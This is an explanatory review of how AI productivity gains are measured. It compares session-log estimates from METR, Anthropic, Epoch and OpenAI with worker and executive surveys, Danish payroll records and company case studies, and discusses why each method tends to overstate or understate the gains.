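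When a user types to several agents during the same time window, METR counts that window only once, so parallel work raises the measured speedup. This is appropriate if the user needs all the results.

### Anthropic's 80% and the 17% that follows from it

Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Anthropic, 2025) applied the method to 100,000 conversations from Claude's chat website, so the data mostly show people using an assistant rather than an agent. Claude estimated from the text how long a competent professional would have needed to do the task and how long the user spent typing, reading and thinking.

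By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and Claude cut the time by about 80%, a 5x speedup. The saving was about 95% for compiling information from reports but only 20% for checking diagnostic images, which experts already do quickly.

To test the judge, Tamkin and McCrory gave Claude the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software jobs for which developers had recorded their hours. On a logarithmic scale, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the recorded times, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own forecasts. That's respectable, since Claude knew nothing else about the projects. But the correlation only shows whether Claude ranks long and short jobs correctly. It would be the same if Claude tripled every estimate, which would also triple every speedup.

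Claude tended to overestimate how long jobs take, especially short ones. If it estimates half an hour for a job that takes ten minutes without AI, and the user spends six minutes on it with AI, the method gives a speedup of 5x when the true figure is 1.7x.

Tamkin and McCrory then estimated the effect on the whole US economy. They matched the conversations to O*NET, the US government's database of the tasks in each occupation, and weighted each task by the wages paid for it. The tasks people used Claude for made up about 11% of total wages. METR summarises the rest of the calculation as 0.11 × ln 5, or roughly 17%. Spread over ten years, that is the 1.8% a year that Tamkin and McCrory report, which would double the rate of US labour productivity growth since 2019.

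The sum uses Hulten's approximation, which assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. If the tasks could not replace one another at all, the same inputs would give a gain of just under 10%. The estimate also assumes that everyone adopts AI within ten years and that AI does not improve, so Tamkin and McCrory don't offer it as a forecast.

METR's main objection is that a task on the O*NET list is a group of tasks. For example, one entry for secretaries covers preparing invoices, reports, memos, letters and other documents. Suppose a secretary spends ten hours a week on this, two of them writing memos from material someone has already put together. If Claude makes those memos 5x as fast, the ten hours become 8.4, a speedup of 1.19x. But the calculation applies the 5x to all ten hours, as if the work now took only two. If she then writes more memos because they have become quick,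 the logs will contain even more 5x tasks.

So a very large speedup in the logs can come with a very small gain in value. This objection suggests that the logs overstate the gain, but we can't tell by how much because they don't cover the secretary's other eight hours. People also choose Claude for the jobs where they expect it to help most, as METR and Tamkin & McCrory point out.

Tamkin and McCrory's most important caveat is that their method can't observe the time people spend outside the chat checking an answer, correcting it or continuing in another session. They think this is one reason randomised trials usually find smaller savings.

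*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) updated this work. Accounting for tasks that Claude fails at cuts the estimated productivity gain from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points a year, according to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Productivity*, a summary of Anthropic's research. *Anthropic Economic Index*, a summary of the 2026 report, adds that complex tasks had larger speedups but lower success rates.

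A cut of that size is plausible. With a 5x speedup, a person does each task in a fifth of the old time. If one task in five fails and she redoes it by hand, she spends two-fifths of the old time on average, so the speedup falls to 2.5x. The productivity gain is then 0.11 × ln 2.5, or 10% over ten years, which is 1.0% a year. But METR notes that the update still gives every task within an O*NET group the same speedup, so the objection about the secretary remains.

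### Seven people at METR

Amy Deng, a researcher at METR, analysed 5,305 sessions that seven METR technical staff had with Claude Code in January 2026. One model condensed the long logs but kept the code changes, and a second estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to do the same work. Deng told the second model not to count failed or abandoned work, setting up agents, or fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

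The speedups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x once Deng allowed for day-to-day variation. The central estimates for each person were:

| Staff member | Speedup | Main agents running at once, on average | Hours a day with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6x | 2.32 | 11.3 |
| B | 6.3x | 1.52 | 4.1 |
| C | 5.1x | 1.40 | 3.9 |
| D | 3.9x | 1.17 | 2.0 |
| E | 3.3x | 1.19 | 3.0 |
| F | 3.2x | 1.26 | 3.2 |
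| G | 2.1x | 1.05 | 1.3 |

Staff member A, who had the largest speedup, was the only one who averaged more than two agents at once. He often had more than ten terminal windows open, and he wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the work so that an agent could sometimes work alone for one to three hours. This probably helped, but the number of agents can't explain the whole difference, because A ran 2.2 times as many agents as G and had 5.5 times the speedup. He must also have gained more from each agent, or the judge must have overestimated his work by more than G's.

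His total also looks implausible. He used Claude Code for about 11 hours a day on 26 days, which at 11.6x comes to roughly 3,400 hours of ordinary engineering in one month, or well over a year and a half of full-time work. He may have produced that much code and analysis, but it is hard to believe that METR would have paid for that many hours of engineering to get it.

One of his sessions had a speedup of 196x. He typed two messages, and the agent evaluated 23 software tools against a list of requirements, a task the judge estimated would take a person 13 hours. Someone doing this by hand would probably have evaluated only a few promising tools.

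Deng compared the judge's estimates with 34 made by staff, most of them about their own sessions. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two to three of the staff's, and most were higher. The judge tended to count a session as a success when the user simply left, and it read each session separately, so it could count work twice if someone started again after a failure. It also estimated how long a generic engineer would take, whereas METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in. When Deng asked several of them how much faster Claude Code had made their day's tasks, every answer was below the central estimate from the logs.

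These errors are one reason Deng calls the result a soft upper bound on the real gain. Another is that people do extra work when AI makes it quick. In a sample of eight pull requests by one person, about three and a half would not have existed without AI, and they made up 47% of the estimated hours. If the same were true of someone with a 4x speedup, and the extra work were worth nothing, the speedup would fall to 2.1x. The logs also leave out the parts of the day people spend without Claude Code, when most of them gain less.

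The bound is "soft" because it could fail in unusual cases. Someone might gain even more on tasks they do in a chat window, which these logs don't include. Deng thinks this is unlikely for the seven people she studied.

### Days with more than 24 hours of work

Epoch AI used a similar method on the public code for OpenAI's Codex. Epoch had no session logs, so the judges read each pull request and estimated how long an engineer would have needed to write it without AI. Epoch used only merged changes, which avoids having to guess, as with session logs, whether the user kept the result.

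Epoch then added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day. A total above 24 hours is more than anyone could do alone in a day.

| Quarter | Days observed | At least 12 hours of unassisted work | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
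| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch's main result is a rise from 2% to 8% of days, but the 2% is only two days out of 101. The jump after the end of 2025 is stronger evidence because it rests on hundreds of days in each quarter. Even in the latest quarter, three-quarters of the days contained less than 12 hours of unassisted work, so the very large figures come from a minority of days.

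Epoch used three models as judges and took the median estimate. The models closely agreed on which changes were larger, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but for a typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the estimates were moderately too high or too low overall, many days would therefore cross the 24-hour line. The data also don't record how long anyone worked, so a day's output that would have taken 24 hours unassisted could be a 3x speedup for someone who worked eight hours or a 2x speedup for someone who worked twelve.

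### Who runs many agents

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies how people use Codex, mostly with OpenAI's own data on its customers and staff. It counts how many agents people run at once but does not estimate speedups. The figures below give the most agents each person had running at the same moment in the week before June 11, 2026.

About 64% of people with individual accounts and 67% of those with company accounts never ran two agents at once. Most of the others peaked at two. At OpenAI, only 11% never ran more than one at once, and 29% ran five or more at some point. These are weekly peaks, so they aren't comparable with METR's averages, which were below two for six of the seven staff. Together the studies suggest that few people outside AI companies get much of their gain from running agents in parallel.

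Running time is even more concentrated. The median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on June 11, while the top 1% recently averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. But running time is a poor measure of output. Deng notes that METR's staff member A sometimes fed an agent the same instructions in a loop, which can keep it running without doing any real work.

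Token counts can mislead in the same way. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median OpenAI researcher's monthly token output rose more than 50-fold, partly because people moved from chatbots to agents, but nobody thinks the researchers got 50 times as much done.

Heavy users can also dominate an average. At companies with good data on job titles, Codex produced 88% of all the tokens that engineers generated with OpenAI's tools, but the average engineer's share was only 27% because many engineers did not use it. A firm can therefore learn little about its typical employee from a figure for the typical session. About 17% of active users with company accounts had used Codex in the previous four weeks. If those people used it for a quarter of their work and did that part four times as fast, all active users together would save only about 3% of their hours.

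People are also giving agents bigger jobs. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who made at least one request in a month that would take over eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Part of that rise could come from people making more requests, which raises the chance that at least one is big. The estimates also cover all the work people requested, whether or not the agent succeeded.

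### Long tasks and a ten-minute assumption

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) compares two products from the AI company Perplexity. Search answers questions, and Computer is an agent that can browse, write code and produce documents. The researchers found 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same user sent nearly identical requests to both. They estimate that the average task took a person 269 minutes with Search and 36 minutes with Computer, a 7.5x speedup over people who already had an AI assistant.

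In the logs, Computer ran for 26 minutes on average. The other ten minutes are assumed time for human oversight, and nearly all of the 269 minutes is an estimate of how long a person would need to perform the agent's actions by hand. If the user does something else while the agent runs, they spend only the ten minutes, and the speedup is about 27x. If checking takes an hour instead, the speedup is 4.5x.

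*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, an article by Yang, one of the study's researchers, reports that Computer would still be faster if oversight took 24 times as long. This is a useful test of the assumed times, but not of whether a person would have performed the same actions. An agent may read 40 web pages where a person would have stopped at five. Yang also cautions that the users were early adopters and that the figures are rough orders of magnitude.

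PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* criticizes the study because Perplexity helped write it. It contrasts the study's result with research from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, which found that automating work with AI could slow people down by 17.7% once they had checked the output.

The Perplexity study also offers a simple explanation for why the largest speedups come from long tasks. An agent takes more time to instruct and check than a chatbot, but the person spends less time on each step. Suppose a chatbot takes two minutes of a person's time plus five for every step, and an agent takes 12 minutes plus half a minute for every step. A two-step task takes 12 minutes with the chatbot and 13 with the agent. A 50-step task takes 252 minutes with the chatbot and 37 with the agent, a speedup of 6.8x. This explanation assumes that checking time grows slowly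 with the length of the task, which conflicts with Liang's model of delegated work.

### Change over time, and work that never reaches the log

Logs are most useful for tracking change. If a judge overestimates every task by a factor of two, the figures for last year and this year will both be double their true values, but the percentage growth between them will still be right. This holds only if the judge stays the same and its errors don't depend on the kind of task. Claude underestimated long jobs in Tamkin and McCrory's test, so if people are now giving agents longer ones, a comparison over time could miss some of the growth.

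Logs also cover far more kinds of work than any experiment. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 AI models. Responses that ended with the model calling a software tool rose from 0.3% of tokens in January 2025 to 76.8% in September 2026. The typical use depends on whether one counts tokens or requests, since agent and coding tasks made up about two-thirds of the tokens in a sample from mid-2026 but only a quarter of the requests.

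Logs contain little about what the work was worth, so careless checking still looks like a productivity gain. METR's judge counts a task as successful if the user moves on without complaint, so a report with wrong figures would pass if the user didn't notice the errors.

People also lose time to agents outside the logged session. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026), a survey of engineers about their use of coding agents, 24% of respondents described problems with the tools around the model, such as setup, outages and usage limits, and 18% described the work of checking output. Respondents also spent time on material that colleagues had produced with AI. If one developer generates a long report in five minutes and six colleagues each spend ten minutes reading it, her log shows a large speedup, but no log includes the hour her colleagues lost.

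METR suggests running the log method on a randomised trial, where researchers already have a measure of the real effect. If the log method gave 4x for tasks on which the trial measured 2x, researchers would have a first estimate of how much to discount other log-based figures. The trial would have to let people run several agents at once, which METR's first trial did not.

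## What workers and executives report, set against payrolls and accounts

Session logs leave out the parts of a job that people do without AI. A survey can cover the whole job, including meetings, but respondents have to guess how much they would have done without AI, and researchers can rarely check their guesses. Some researchers have compared workers' answers with their pay records, and others have asked executives about revenue and staff numbers as well as productivity. In both cases, people reported larger gains than the researchers could find in the pay records or the revenue and staff numbers.

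### Technical workers who report a 3x speedup

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. METR asked them separately about speed (how much longer their tasks would take without AI) and value (how much more their work was worth to their team or its leaders). The median answer on speed was 3x. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

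METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI. It also asked how many copies of them, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the third, but the gains implied by the two sets of answers differed noticeably. METR expected the number of copies to be the highest figure, because two people who have to coordinate rarely do twice as much as one, but it wasn't clearly higher. The wording alone accounts for the gap between 1.4x and 2x, which is larger than the entire gain in most field studies.

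METR had predicted that gains in speed would exceed gains in value because of "Cadillac tasks", the extra work that people do only because AI makes it quick. It was surprised that the gap wasn't larger.

METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median answer was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and people expected 2.5x by March 2027. The 1.3x is close to the gain developers in METR's first trial thought they were getting at about that time, though the trial measured a slowdown. Some people in the survey's broader group may really have gained, but the agreement shows only that both groups had similar impressions.

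METR checked whether people's answers contradicted each other. For example, some said that their activities took up more than 150% of their working time, and others claimed more experience with agents than with language models in general. Only about a third of respondents had no such problems, but METR judged just 10 of the original 359 responses bad enough to remove. Answers to the three value questions were moderately correlated. These checks catch careless answers but not mistaken ones, because a developer who wrongly believes that AI doubles her output can answer all three questions consistently.

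The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because an AI model estimated the salaries and some people offered more than their estimated pay. Employers also get most of the value of their workers' work, so what a worker would pay for AI is a poor measure of the value it adds.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew that developers in the first trial had misjudged their own speed, or they may have overcorrected. AI may also help less with their work, or they may have less freedom to switch to tasks where it helps more. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff were more realistic. If that is right, other respondents would probably have given lower answers had they known about the trial.

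METR also looked more closely at seven people who claimed at least a 10x gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others, whose claims didn't match its sense of what agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount, though METR thought this was a gain in output more than in value. The last two gave too little information to judge. Seven cases are too few to show how often people exaggerate, and METR relied partly on intuition, but it found no convincing example of a 10x gain in value.

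The medians are probably too high for technical workers in general because of who responded. METR found people through its staff's contacts, GitHub, academic directories and X, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. People who report larger gains also tend to use AI more, and they may be more willing to complete a long survey about it.

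### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, report a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the US and UK. Google sells AI models, so it has an interest in the result. The average reported saving was nearly seven hours a week. That average covers only scientists who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), so the average for all 637 is lower.

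Saving seven hours of a 40-hour week is a 1.21x speedup, far below the 3x in METR's survey. The groups surveyed differ, but so do the questions they were asked. Someone who is three times as fast does 120 hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week, so she would have to say that AI saves her 80 hours a week. Few people would give that answer, because a question about hours saved makes them think of their usual week. When asked how long today's tasks would have taken by hand, they can count all the extra work they now do. The wording alone might explain much of the difference between a 21% gain and a 200% gain.

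In Hall's Scientific American article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu says that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved don't already allow for checking, spending a quarter of them on it (1.75 hours) lowers the speedup from 1.21x to 1.15x.

About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data. Suppose a laboratory can test four ideas a month and used to have four new ones. If AI helps its scientists produce six, the backlog grows by two a month, and the number of tests stays the same. The laboratory could still gain by testing the best four of the six.

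That depends on how good the extra ideas are. Codreanu said in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that the survey didn't examine their quality, though he suspects many are worth considering. About half of the scientists also said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. If AI does have that effect, some of the hours they put back into research may go to work that is easier to finish but less valuable.

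The gain from AI probably varies a lot by field. A mathematician can check a proof at her desk, and in computational subjects researchers can often go from idea to result without leaving the computer. But a biologist who gets a prediction about a protein still has to make and test it, so checking the AI's answer takes as long as doing the experiment. The 637 scientists came from online panels, and Hall warns that frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

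*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study by OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, covers 1,819 scientists who had signed up for the company's plan for academic researchers. They followed up on AI output, for example by asking for a correction, after about a third of their requests. This figure comes from usage records, so it doesn't rely on memory, but it misses any checking outside the chat. In an accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. That is a forecast by people who had chosen to use the product, so it is weak evidence of how much faster they work now.

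### Finance chiefs report 1.8% but imply 0.6%

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 senior finance executives at US companies in late 2025 and early 2026. The executives estimated how much AI had changed their firm's output per worker, revenue and number of employees. The revenue and employee estimates together imply a second measure of the productivity gain. For example, if an executive says that AI raised output per worker by 3% and revenue by 1% without changing the number of employees, the reported gain is 3% but the implied gain is 1%.

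| Gain in output per worker due to AI | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, all firms | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Reported, firms with at least 500 employees | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Reported, smaller firms | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and employment, all firms | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The reported gain for 2025 was three times the implied one. Reported gains exceeded implied gains in every group of industries and at both large and small firms. The implied gain in 2025 was about 0.8% in finance and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services such as retail. For 2026, executives' answers in finance and high-skill services imply gains of more than 2%. Executives chose from ranges such as "1 to 5%", which Baslandze and colleagues converted to midpoints, but using the top or bottom of each range didn't remove the gap between reported and implied gains.

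They think the gap arises mainly because revenue takes time to catch up. A company whose staff produce better work this year may not win more customers until next year. In all four groups of industries, the reported gain for 2025 about equalled the implied gain for 2026, as this explanation would predict. But both figures come from the same executives, and the 2026 figure is a forecast. The executives have predicted their firms' total sales fairly accurately in the past, but that doesn't show they can tell how much of those sales is due to AI.

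Other explanations are possible. If every firm in an industry produces more with AI, competition may push prices down, so that customers get the benefit and revenue barely moves. Executives may also hear about successful AI projects more often than about the hours staff spend correcting AI's mistakes. The implied gain isn't an independent check on either explanation, because it rests on the executives' own estimates of what AI did to revenue and employment. Baslandze and colleagues call it "measured", but it doesn't come from the firms' accounts.

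Both figures are small partly because most firms had hardly started investing in AI. At least half of the executives reported no gain in 2025, and the median firm spent only about $2,000 on AI that year. It planned to spend about $35,000 in 2026, which is roughly $300 per person at the median size of 118 employees. The software company that doubled its pull requests was paying $856 per developer per month for Claude Code alone. Among firms that had invested in AI, the implied gain in 2025 was larger, at 0.8% to 1.5% depending on the industry. The national average can therefore be under 1% even if a few firms gain a great deal.

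### Danish workers' pay

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers to tax records of their monthly earnings and hours, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. The workers came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 occupations in which chatbots seemed most useful, including software development, teaching, accounting and customer support.

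On average, people who used chatbots said they saved 2.8% of their working hours, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. Experiments in some of the same occupations found gains of more than 15%. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that experimenters chose the jobs where AI helps most, and that real workplaces gave people less support. Limited use could also account for the gap, since a 15% gain on a fifth of someone's work saves 2.6% of their hours.

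They compared how the pay of users and non-users changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They found no detectable effect on earnings or hours up to June 2024 and could rule out an average effect of more than 1%. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) extended the records to December 2024 and again found no effect, ruling out anything above 2%. The result was the same for daily chatbot users and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day.

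Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar workers who didn't use chatbots, and users without encouragement earned 4% more. But these users already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so a researcher with only the 2024 figures might have wrongly credited AI with the whole difference.

Chatbots may have raised productivity despite these results, because employers rarely pass on all of a productivity gain in wages. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that workers received 3% to 7% of the value of the time they reported saving. Someone who saves one hour in eight can produce about 14% more, but if 7% of that gain reached her pay, she would earn only 1% more, too small a change for the 2026 analysis to detect. The estimate assumes the reported savings are accurate, so if workers exaggerated them, the share that reached their pay was larger.

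Workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't change their total hours by more than 2% compared with other workplaces, so firms don't appear to have kept the gain by employing many fewer people. Firms could also have produced more with the same staff, but the study can't test that because its data on firms' revenue stop in 2022.

Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, while fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. At workplaces with AI initiatives, such as training or encouragement to use chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of chatbots. About 35% of these new tasks involved reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Many teachers had started checking for homework written by AI, and one in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because of the technology. AI can therefore save a person an hour while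 creating work for her or for someone else, so a survey that measures only the time saved will overstate the gain.

Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users, and the pay of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than that of other employed Danes. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, since people often change occupation for better pay. Too few people moved to affect average pay.

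Humlum and Vestergaard's records end in December 2024, before agents came into wide use, so they can't show what agents do to pay. Their comparison of users with non-users would also miss any effect that raised or lowered everyone's pay. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) instead compared whole occupations by how much of their work language models could affect, and found that earnings rose in the most exposed occupations after ChatGPT came out. That method doesn't show whether the people whose pay rose used AI, and it would also pick up anything else that raised pay in those occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the 11 occupations they studied kept a stable share of Denmark's total earnings, about 20%.

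For agents, the closest equivalent is Chen and Stratton's work on software firms, which also found that a gain at one stage, recorded code, mostly failed to carry through to the next, finished software. Because the gain was in recorded code, workers' misjudgement can't explain why it didn't carry through. Some of the gap between what people report and what accounts show may have the same cause, with workers correctly noticing that they finish certain tasks sooner while the firm sells little more.

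### Whether people always overestimate

Researchers have sometimes been able to compare people's impressions with a direct measurement of the same work.

| Who | What they believed | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced open-source developers, early 2025 | AI cut their time by 20% | Tasks took 19% longer |
| Developers writing a simple web server | AI made them about 35% faster | 56% faster |
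| 252 doctors using AI to write up notes | 86.5% thought it took less time | No link between a doctor's impression and the change in her time |

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* covers all three cases and concludes that expectations systematically exceed results. That conclusion doesn't hold for the web-server experiment it describes, where developers underestimated their gain. Their task was short, self-contained and identical for everyone, while the open-source developers worked on large projects they already knew well. People may therefore overestimate their gains from AI mainly when they have to fit its output into something complicated, but this is only a guess because there is just one clear example of underestimation.

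If the percentages in the two software studies are cuts in time, both groups misjudged their speedup by a factor of about 1.5, in opposite directions. The open-source developers thought it was 1.25x when it was 0.84x, and the web-server group thought it was 1.54x when it was 2.26x. An error of that size could make a tool that does nothing look like a 1.3x gain, but not a 3x one. So the 3x in METR's survey probably reflects a real speedup on the tasks that people chose to do, while the 1.3x they recalled for March 2025 might not. Errors could be larger with agents, because someone who checks on several of them between other jobs has little idea how long each task took her.

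The doctors misjudged their time savings in a different way. Those who used the AI tool more spent less time on their notes, by about 30 seconds per scheduled hour for every ten-percentage-point rise in the share of visits where they used it. But doctors who thought they were saving time were no more likely to be saving it than those who didn't. A hospital that asked its doctors whether to keep the tool would have learned that they liked it, but not which of them it helped.

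Sellers' claims about these tools were also too high. Microsoft publicised an average saving of five minutes per patient visit for DAX Copilot. In a study of 99 clinicians, time spent on records fell by about 46 seconds per patient, and after-hours time on records rose. In a randomised trial with 238 doctors, DAX Copilot had no statistically significant effect, while a competitor, Nabla, cut the time spent on each note by 9.5%. Doctors in that trial used the tools in only about a third of visits, which would shrink the average effect. But if they had saved five minutes in each of those visits, the average saving over all visits would still be about 1.7 minutes, about twice the saving in the study of 99 clinicians.

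Surveys and trials also attract different people, so their results would differ even if everyone judged their own speed perfectly. METR's second trial lost developers who didn't want to work without AI, as Becker and colleagues noted, while its survey may have attracted them. To separate misjudgement from these differences, researchers would have to ask people about their speed and also time them, as both software studies in the table did. Nobody in either study ran several agents at once, the way of working that produces the largest claims, so we don't know how well people judge their speed when they do.

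## Case studies: firms that reorganise work, and AI laboratories

A survey may find that workers feel three times as fast without showing how their jobs have changed. Interviews and inside access to a company give more detail, but they cover few firms, mostly keen users of AI. Anthropic has interviewed some of its business customers and published figures on its own staff, who report some of the largest gains.

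### Fifty-eight companies that use Claude

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), by Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, draws on 66 interviews with managers and employees at 58 US companies. The researchers looked for variety, and the firms range from start-ups built around AI to century-old manufacturers, law firms and trucking companies (Faisal, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, 2026). They describe three patterns: managers direct automation, staff experiment with AI, or jobs are reorganised around it.

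Managers who push AI can also use it to monitor their staff. 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, describes supervisors who used AI-generated reports on workload and error rates to ask workers in real time why their efficiency had dropped. Cawley's *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* (2026) also reports that workers felt watched.

In one of the experiments by staff, a quality inspector at a chemical plant built a program to monitor filtration rates. The inspector had never programmed before and learned from Claude that the language was called Python. The plant had apparently managed without such a program, so building it may be a "Cadillac task".

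One law firm reorganised its training because AI can now draft some of the legal documents that junior lawyers used to learn from drafting. Junior and senior lawyers now review the AI's drafts together. If a draft used to take a junior lawyer six hours, and reviewing the AI's version takes the two lawyers an hour each, the firm saves four hours. But one of the two remaining hours is a senior lawyer's, whose time is scarcer.

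The interviews covered nearly 300 uses of AI. Among those with a clear benefit, 55% raised the firm's output and 19% cut its costs, according to 虎嗅网. Only 7% directly benefited employees, and 1% gave them more rest. The 1% may be too low, because people have reason to hide the time they save. One executive found that employees kept quiet about the ten hours a week AI saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. Saving ten hours of a 40-hour week is a 1.33x speedup, but none of it would show up in the firm's accounts.

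The largest claim came from a start-up that said it would need four times as many staff without AI. This is hard to convert into a speedup, because a larger firm needs extra staff just to handle coordination, and the start-up might never have had the money to hire that many people. About two-thirds of the companies had reduced hiring because of AI, and nine had cut back on outsourcing, such as for software development, customer service and legal work. Only two had eliminated jobs through automation and laid people off.

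### What held the companies back

AI Founders' *Anthropic Asked 58 Customers Where AI Paid Off* (2026) identifies human review of AI output as the main constraint. Chen and Stratton found the same problem in software companies' code reviews, but here it affects every kind of document. Some interviewees complained of "Claude grenades", long AI-written texts that heavy users send to colleagues. One was a seven-page set of instructions for an IT team. Such a text may take the sender seconds to produce and each reader more than ten minutes to understand. At another company, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast used outdated assumptions.

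Software built by staff also needs someone to maintain it. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI, but gave up after working out the cost. A speedup measured only on the initial build leaves out maintenance.

Anthropic's interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles. AI Founders goes further, saying that tools which fitted quietly into existing work mostly did not prove worthwhile. That may be true, since moving people to the remaining bottleneck should turn a faster task into more output. But the interviews can't show how much of the gain came from reorganising, because companies are more likely to rearrange jobs around a tool that already works.

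All 58 companies use Claude, and the researchers work for its maker. The sample leaves out firms that tried Claude and gave it up, and customers may hold back criticism when talking to a supplier. The interviews were anonymous, which should help with candour but prevents outsiders from checking the claims. With 66 interviews at 58 companies, at least 50 companies were interviewed only once. Wilmers and colleagues don't present the sample as representative, so the percentages can't be used to estimate the gain for US business as a whole.

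### Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic reported in an essay on how AI helps to build AI that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount per person had been roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It rose in 2025, when Claude began running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic added that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

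*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) described the company's work more broadly. Code per person, sales per salesperson and the number of contracts processed had risen. By August, agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. The same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than a company average, which would rise anyway if Anthropic hired more experienced people, and the share of junior staff in its technical departments had fallen from 21% to 14% since early 2025. The sales figure is the weakest evidence of the three, because salespeople close more deals when demand for a product is growing, whatever tools they use.

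Anthropic's staff have the same trouble keeping up with agents as its customers do. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Even a model that worked instantly would therefore shorten those sessions by only a fifth. The share of interactive sessions that staff used to manage agents rose from 10% to 22%. Technical staff who don't manage people spent 16% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

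### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what it does mean. Kwa assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI did nothing for the other half, and that they divide their time sensibly. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where the elasticity of substitution is 1, the gain in research output is:

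8^0.5 = 2.83x

The result hardly changes with a different elasticity, which is surprising, because the elasticity made a large difference when we knew the speedup. Here we instead know how much code people produced, which depends on both how fast they code and how long they spend coding.

At a low elasticity, researchers spend little time on code, so to produce eight times as much they must be coding extremely fast, which frees many hours for the rest of the job. At a high elasticity they code nearly all day, and a much smaller speedup is enough. The two effects nearly cancel, as Kwa's figures show:

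| Elasticity (s) | Coding speedup needed for 8x the code | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The near-perfect cancellation is partly luck. For elasticities close to 1, the choice of elasticity stops affecting the result when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to the 8-fold rise used here. If code output rose 20-fold, elasticities from 0.5 to 2 would give gains from 3.4x to 6x. The method will therefore become less precise if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

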